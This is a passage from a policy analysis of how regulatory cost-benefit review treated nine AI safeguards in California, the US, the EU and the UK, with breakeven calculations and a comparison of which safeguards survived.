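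These opinions can be read as showing that review tilts attention towards costs. The Regulatory Policy Committee's *About us* describes the committee's purpose as better regulation, fewer unnecessary burdens on business and economic growth. In 2014 the committee gave a red rating to an assessment of plain packaging for cigarettes because the health department had treated tobacco companies' lost profits as an indirect cost. The committee insisted that they were a direct cost, since the measure was meant to reduce sales. By that logic, profits lost from banning an AI system would also be a direct cost.

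Political pressure pushes in the same direction. Figueiredo reported that in March 2026 the government was reviewing whether the committee's work had slowed reforms, although the Royal Statistical Society put the expected saving from replacing it at only about £500,000 a year. Business Quarter's *Government revives business regulation reform executive* (2026) describes a target to cut the administrative cost of regulation by a quarter, or £5.6 billion a year. In November, Gibson argued for overdue reviews of old rules, largely because they could identify excessive burdens on business, though such reviews could equally find rules that are too weak.

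The other reading is that reviewers test what they can and leave values to ministers and parliaments. This fits several cases that have little to do with compliance costs. The committee gave a red rating to plans for stricter strike ballots because the government had not shown how large the problem was. It faulted a plan to require Covid-19 vaccination for health and care staff partly because there was no evidence that hospitals and care homes would avoid critical staff shortages. A panel of economists also has no special authority to decide what dignity is worth, so it is reasonable for the panel not to demand a price.

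The second reading explains better why reviewers accept unpriced benefits, but it doesn't explain why they ask so little about the facts behind them. How often hiring software wrongly rejects people and how much testing reduces the error are empirical questions. In the opinions on the AI Act, AI liability and online safety, the reviewers asked far more detailed questions about costs than about such facts. This is a small sample, since the UK committee alone issued over 4,600 opinions in its first 15 years, many of them informal. But if reviewers keep sending back cost estimates while accepting assessments that leave harms unestimated, only the cost estimates will improve with each draft, even if no reviewer is biased.

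The UK committee could change this without a new remit, because it already requires evidence for the preferred option. When a rule's main benefit has no price, the committee could refuse a green rating until the department publishes a breakeven point and its reasons for expecting the rule to reach it.

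## What happened to AI safeguards after assessment

If pricing a safeguard's benefit protects the safeguard, those with priced benefits should survive negotiations and changes of government more often than those without. Nine safeguards from California, the US federal government, the EU and the UK allow a rough test.

### California's package of three safeguards

In November 2024 the California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA) proposed three main safeguards. Many businesses would have to audit their cybersecurity every year. Businesses would also have to assess privacy risks before using people's data in certain ways. A business that used automated technology for significant decisions, such as hiring or lending, would have to tell people in advance, explain the technology on request and, with some exceptions, let them opt out.

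In the official study of the proposal, *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment*, Behnke, Chang and colleagues (2024) estimated the first-year cost at $3.5 billion. For the automated-decision rules, they assumed each business would need 240 to 360 hours of a software developer's time at $91.14 an hour. They didn't know how many of the 52,326 businesses covered by California's privacy law used automated-decision technology, so they averaged three guesses: a quarter, half and all of them.

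30,524 businesses × $27,342 = about $835 million

The economists priced this cost despite a lack of data. But they wrote that no data existed to quantify the benefits of the automated-decision rules, so they described those benefits in words, as less discrimination and more control over personal data.

The only benefit they priced was a fall in cybercrime, which they credited to the audits and risk assessments together. For 2027:

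$2.4 billion × 5 × 12.6% = $1.5 billion

The $2.4 billion is a forecast of the losses Californians would report to the FBI from seven crimes, including ransomware and identity theft. The economists multiplied it by five because only about 20% of one ransomware group's victims had gone to the authorities. The 12.6% comes from an IBM survey and is how much more than the average a data breach cost organisations that seriously neglected security rules. It doesn't measure how much crime an audit prevents.

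The forecast then grows by about 52% a year, which takes the benefit to $66.3 billion in 2036. That figure implies Californians would lose about $526 billion to these crimes that year, more than a tenth of the state's current annual output. If cybercrime instead stayed at its 2027 level, the benefit over ten years would be about $15 billion, still more than the package's cost of $9.7 billion. If the economists had also counted only reported losses, the ten-year benefit would be $3 billion, less than the package's cost.

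### How the agency narrowed the text

In May 2025 the agency scaled back the proposal. CPPA's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* lists the changes, and the table shows the main changes to the automated-decision rules.

| Subject | Proposed | Adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Technology covered | Replaces human decisions or substantially facilitates them | Replaces or substantially replaces human decisions |
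| Decisions covered | Included insurance, criminal justice and essential goods | Finance, housing, education, work and healthcare |
| Profiling of workers, students and people in public places | Covered | Not covered unless it leads to a significant decision |
| Software that analyses faces or bodies | Business must check that it works and doesn't discriminate | No separate duty |
| After a decision against someone | Notice of their rights within 15 days | No separate notice |

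The first change matters most for hiring software. An employer no longer has to comply if a recruiter understands the program's ranking, looks at other relevant information and has the authority to overrule the ranking, even if the recruiter follows it nearly every time.

CPPA's usual reason was to "simplify implementation for businesses at this time". It also wanted to bring the rules closer to those of other jurisdictions, and said it might return to some of the definitions later. It now expected that only 5,233 businesses would have to comply with the automated-decision rules, 83% fewer than the average in the first study. That is 10% of the businesses under the privacy law, a share the agency estimated from its own "knowledge and expertise".

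The next table shows how the cost of each part changed over ten years. The "proposed" column is a reconstruction. It starts with each part's first-year cost and, for every part except the updates, adds 22.5% of that cost (the midpoint of the economists' range) for each of the next nine years. The column adds up to the official total of $9.7 billion.

| Part of the package | Proposed | Adopted | Change | Priced benefit |
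|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity audits | $6.2bn | $3.4bn | −45% | Yes |
| Risk assessments | $0.62bn | $0.62bn | About 0% | Yes, shared with audits |
| Automated decisions | $2.5bn | $0.45bn | −82% | No |
| Updates to existing privacy rules | $0.37bn | $0.33bn | −11% | No |

The estimated cost of the automated-decision rules fell the most, almost entirely because they cover fewer businesses. The cost per business barely changed, going from roughly $83,000 to $86,000. The agency therefore cut costs mainly by leaving more people unprotected. The fall in audit costs looks larger than it was because only part of it came from lighter requirements, which the agency estimated would save 25% of the hours. The agency also decided that existing law already required some of the work, so it should never have counted as a cost.

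In a smaller cut, the agency deleted six provisions and saved businesses over $51.6 million. Five of the six would have required businesses to tell people that they could complain to the authorities if they thought their privacy rights had been violated. The saving hides a loss because it isn't offset by any figure for the complaints that people will now never make.

The estimated benefit rose from $186 billion to $282 billion while the rules got lighter. The agency attributes this to gains that keep growing once the rules are fully in place. Most of the increase probably comes from starting the ten-year period a year later. Dropping the first year and adding another at the end, at the same growth rate, gives about $285 billion. None of this benefit comes from the automated-decision rules, but in the package's total it more than covers their cost.

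CPPA's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025) presented the approved rules as part of the strongest privacy protections in the country. Consumer Reports (2025) had called the narrowing of their scope disappointing. CalChamber, the state's chamber of commerce, still thought the narrowed rules harmful and dismissed the economic analysis as "paper-thin". Businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the automated-decision rules.

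### A label for predictive tools in American hospitals

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, certifies software for patient records. Under a rule from ONC (2024), from January 2025 such software had to give users 31 facts about any predictive tool it offered to help staff make decisions, such as an alert for sepsis. These included who built and paid for the tool, what data it learned from, how well it performed and what its known risks were. Developers also had to manage those risks. ONC wanted hospitals to be able to judge whether a tool was fair, appropriate, valid, effective and safe.

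The requirement lasted less than two years. In December 2025, under a new president, the health department (HHS) proposed to remove it along with much of the rest of the certification programme. Healthcare Dive counted 34 of the programme's 60 criteria that the proposal would remove. HHS expected the whole proposal to save $1.53 billion. Landi (2026) reports in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* that ONC significantly scaled back its plans in the final rule of October 2026. The rule removed only 14 criteria, but it still cut the disclosures and the duty to manage risks, both of which end on 28 December 2026.

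The department's estimate of the savings rose slightly, to $1.55 billion. Either the 20 criteria that ONC decided to keep cost developers very little, or ONC recalculated the rest of the estimate. The estimate covers the entire rule, so it doesn't show how much of the saving comes from dropping the label.

Savings in compliance costs don't account for harm to patients from worse tools. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) reports that ONC addressed the lost protection by arguing that clinicians rarely opened the disclosures during care, that the burden discouraged investment, and that algorithm safety was a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and a federal rule against discrimination. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) gives the proposal's justification as a lack of demonstrated clinical utility.

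This kind of argument is fair, since a label can't protect anyone if nobody reads it. But a large majority of the public comments opposed the removal, and some commenters pointed out that the labels were intended for the hospital committees that choose and monitor software. Evidence about busy clinicians has little bearing on those committees. Many of the tools also fall outside the FDA's reviews. Hospitals can still demand the same facts in their contracts, though this will be easier for large hospitals than for small ones.

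A breakeven calculation would have shown how much depended on this. Suppose the label accounted for the entire $1.55 billion. At the transport department's $14.2 million per statistical life:

$1.55 billion ÷ $14.2 million = about 109 deaths

Keeping the label would then have been worthwhile if it prevented 109 deaths over the estimate's whole period. The true threshold is lower, because the label caused only part of the cost. Certified records support more than 96% of US hospitals, so 109 is a small number, but ONC would still have needed some evidence that the label led hospitals to choose better tools.

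Medicare, the federal health insurer for older people, is testing AI that decides whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and human review raised the approval rate to 84%. Reviewers approved more than half of the requests the AI had not. Nonalgorithmic notes that the public learned this only through a lawsuit over government records. An agency with similar records from hospitals could estimate how often predictive tools fail and whether disclosure helps.

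ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) links the final rule to the order behind the federal cost cap, which gives agencies credit for savings without subtracting lost benefits. Congress's audit office, GAO, also reported on the rule in *Department of Health and Human Services*. The report's summary states that GAO "found" that the rule reduces burden and supports innovation, but the letter below it attributes that finding to the health department. GAO was checking whether the department had followed the required procedures, so its report is not independent evidence of the savings.

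### Two EU duties that the Commission had not assessed

In 2021, the European Commission considered a separate fundamental rights impact assessment but discarded it because organisations that use high-risk AI usually already have to assess the risks to personal data. The Commission thought they could interpret that duty broadly enough to cover other rights.

The European Parliament disagreed, and in June 2023 it voted to make nearly every organisation that used a high-risk system carry out such an assessment, and to have most of them give outside bodies, such as equality organisations, six weeks to respond. Member states' governments had not included the duty in their version. The compromise became Article 27, which applies to public bodies, private providers of public services, and firms that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. An ordinary private employer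 that buys hiring software doesn't have to do an assessment. Article 27 also lets organisations build on their data protection assessment, which partly addresses the Commission's worry about duplication.

The Commission did not put a price on the cost or benefit of this duty in its assessment. The duty still became law, in a narrower form that resulted from ordinary negotiation between two institutions.

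The Act's duties for the most powerful general-purpose models have an even weaker link to the 2021 study. The Commission's proposal regulated AI by its use and had no separate rules for a model that can write essays, code and medical advice. Member states added provisions on general-purpose AI in late 2022. The Parliament added stricter ones for "foundation models" in June 2023, after ChatGPT became popular. That November, France, Germany and Italy argued for codes of conduct instead of binding rules for such models, and talks on the Act nearly stalled.

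The final Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must also reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties took effect in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026.

The Commission never published an impact assessment of these duties. A 2016 agreement between the EU institutions lets the Parliament and the member states assess their own substantial amendments but doesn't require them to. The EU therefore adopted its main safeguard against AI catastrophe without an official estimate of its costs, a breakeven probability or even a qualitative score. Skipping the assessment saved time, which was arguably necessary given how fast the models were improving. But it also means there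 is no official reasoning to check the 10²⁵ threshold against if developers ask to raise it or critics ask to lower it.

### The AI liability proposal and the digital omnibus

The proposal for AI liability rules had far more analysis behind it. In September 2022 the Commission proposed to let courts order AI firms to disclose evidence and, in some cases, presume that a firm's breach of its duties had caused the damage. In its assessment, the Commission put a price on market growth and lower legal costs, but not on the extra compensation for victims. The Parliament's research service published a second assessment in 2024, in which it favoured rules with a wider scope.

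On 11 February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement". It gave no new estimate of costs or benefits. Member states had shown little enthusiasm, and some legislators thought the EU's revised rules on defective products made the proposal unnecessary. Those rules now cover software and apply to products sold from 9 December 2026. They help people whom a product injures or whose property it damages, but not someone whose only loss is a job that biased software denied them. The withdrawal therefore left the largest gap in protection against the harms that were hardest to price.

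Axel Voss, the member of the European Parliament in charge of the proposal, blamed industry lobbying. People also suspected American pressure, because the US vice-president, JD Vance, criticised Europe's technology rules at a summit in Paris that same day. The Commission denied this and said it wanted to make Europe more competitive. The timing is weak evidence of American pressure, since officials draft an annual work programme over many weeks.

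In November 2025 the Commission proposed the "digital omnibus", a set of amendments to the EU's digital laws. The requirements for high-risk AI systems were due to start in August 2026. The proposal would postpone them until technical standards were ready, or until December 2027 or August 2028 at the latest. It would also replace firms' duty to train their staff in AI with a duty on governments to encourage training, and spare some firms from registering systems they considered exempt.

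The stated reason for the delay was that the bodies writing the standards were late and many countries had not yet set up the authorities to enforce the law. Firms would have had to comply without knowing exactly how. This is a good reason to postpone some duties, but a weaker one for those that need no technical standard, such as the one in Article 27, which the delay also covers.

The Commission published a staff paper with the omnibus instead of a full impact assessment. It said the wider package could save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029, but it did not estimate how many people would suffer discrimination or other harm during the delay of 16 months or more. This gap goes back to the 2021 assessment, in which the Commission called the reduction in risks to rights "not quantifiable", so it had no figure for harm to set against the saving when it came to postpone the rules.

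In May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed on fixed dates of December 2027 for uses such as hiring and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. They intended the change to become law before the original deadline in August. Although the bill was meant to lighten the rules, they also restored the duty to register and added a new safeguard for dignity, a ban on AI that makes sexual images of real people without their consent.

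### Automated decisions in the UK

Before 2025, UK law generally barred organisations from making significant decisions about people by purely automated means unless a contract required the decision, the law authorised it or the person had explicitly agreed to it. The Data (Use and Access) Act, which became law in June 2025, keeps those limits mainly for decisions based on sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. Organisations may automate most other significant decisions if they inform the person, let them contest the result and offer them human review.

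An employer may therefore let software reject applicants without human review, provided that the applicants can ask for it. The stricter rule for sensitive data helps less than it seems to because, as Frontier Economics warned the government in 2023, AI can deduce a disability from data that don't include it.

The government expected the bill to save businesses roughly £19.5 million a year, excluding the effects of its register of pipes and cables. The figure counts only direct effects on business, so weaker protection for applicants can't reduce it.

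The saving is small enough that even a rough estimate of the harm could have mattered. Suppose the changes to automated decisions accounted for all of the £19.5 million. At £12,600 per case, the top of the lower band for injury to feelings:

£19.5 million ÷ £12,600 = about 1,550 cases

If the change led to 1,550 more cases of discrimination a year across the UK, the harm would cancel out the saving. Automation might also reduce discrimination where software replaces a biased manager. The net effect could be positive or negative, which is a reason to collect data on rejected applicants before and after the change.

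### Nine safeguards compared

The outcomes below are for the safeguards as a whole. "None" in the second column means the official figures described above put no monetary value on the benefit.

| Safeguard | Priced benefit | Main unpriced benefit | Outcome | Official reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California: cybersecurity audits | Less cybercrime | Less distress over stolen data | Adopted, with lighter duties phased in | Clarity and time to comply |
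| California: risk assessments | Less cybercrime | Privacy | Adopted, slightly lighter | Clarity and simpler compliance |
| California: automated decisions | None | Less discrimination, more control | Adopted for 83% fewer firms | Simpler compliance |
| US: facts about predictive tools | None | Safer and fairer care | Adopted 2024, removed 2026 | Little clinical use, high burden |
| EU: fundamental rights impact assessments | None | Protection of rights | Discarded 2021, adopted 2024 in narrow form | Overlap, when discarded |
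| EU: systemic-risk duties | None | Lower chance of catastrophe | Adopted 2024 | Dangers of the most capable models |
| EU: AI liability rules | Market growth, lower legal costs | Compensation for victims | Withdrawn 2025 | No foreseeable agreement |
| EU: high-risk requirements | None | Safety and rights | Adopted 2024, delay agreed 2026 | Late standards |
| UK: limits on automated decisions | None | Human judgement, fair treatment | Loosened 2025 | Wider use of automation |

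Three of the nine safeguards had a priced benefit, and two of them became law and are still law. Four of the six without a priced benefit, the same share, also became law and remain in some form: California's automated-decision rules and the EU's rights assessments, systemic-risk duties and high-risk requirements.

Whether priced or unpriced safeguards did better depends on what counts as survival. If the UK's remaining protections count, five of the six unpriced safeguards survived, a higher rate than for the priced ones. If any serious narrowing or delay counts as failure, only California's risk assessments and the EU's systemic-risk duties survived. The priced group then did better, with one in three surviving, compared with one in six of the unpriced group.

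California offers a better comparison, because the same agency revised all its rules at the same time and under the same political pressure. The automated-decision rules, which had no priced benefit, shrank far more than the audits or the risk assessments. But California's privacy statute requires annual audits, so the agency had less freedom to cut them. The updates to existing rules had no priced benefit either, and their cost fell by only 11%. The agency repeatedly cited simpler compliance to explain its changes, not the lack of a dollar figure for discrimination. Having a priced benefit may have helped the audits, but the documents don't show that it did.

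### Lobbying, elections, trade and amendments

Lobbying may explain several of the retreats. CalChamber complained that the California agency had ignored suggestions from Governor Gavin Newsom and some two dozen legislators in the spring of 2025, yet the agency made its largest cuts that May. At the federal level, the EHR Association (2026), which represents makers of patient-record software, was pleased that the final rule included several of its recommendations and that ONC had dropped some proposals it opposed, so the industry did not simply want fewer rules. The EU's systemic-risk duties are a difficulty for this explanation, because they passed even though companies lobbied against them with partial support from three large governments.

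Elections explain the American case best. One administration created the disclosures and the next removed them, although no new study had shown that hospitals didn't need them. In the EU, the liability withdrawal and the omnibus both came after the elections of June 2024, when the new Commission made competitiveness a priority. Elections don't explain the British case, because the Conservative government had proposed similar changes to the rules on automated decisions in an earlier bill. That bill lapsed when the government called the 2024 election, and Labour revived the changes after winning.

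Trade pressure may have influenced the EU's decisions, but its effect is hard to separate from that of the Commission's own wish to cut burdens, since both would lead to the same decisions in the same months. Trade pressure can't explain why a California agency narrowed its rules, or why two successive British governments proposed to loosen the law on automated decisions.

Legislators added both of the EU safeguards that entered the Act without an assessment, and the later ban on sexual images, by amendment. Parliaments can respond to a new danger or a public scandal without first producing a number. An agency that revises its own rules has to justify the change in terms of burdens, for which it usually has a figure. A missing price may do the most damage after adoption, when officials looking for savings have a figure for a safeguard's costs but only a description of its benefits. The US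 disclosures, the omnibus and the UK changes all fit that pattern. The liability proposal doesn't, because it had priced benefits and the Commission withdrew it without mentioning them.

Nine cases are too few to show which cause matters most. They are also not a random sample, and several are connected because three come from one Californian package and three from one EU law. If the true survival rates were 80% for priced safeguards and 60% for unpriced ones, a researcher would need roughly 80 independent safeguards of each kind to have a good chance of detecting the difference. The researcher would also have to define survival before looking at the outcomes.
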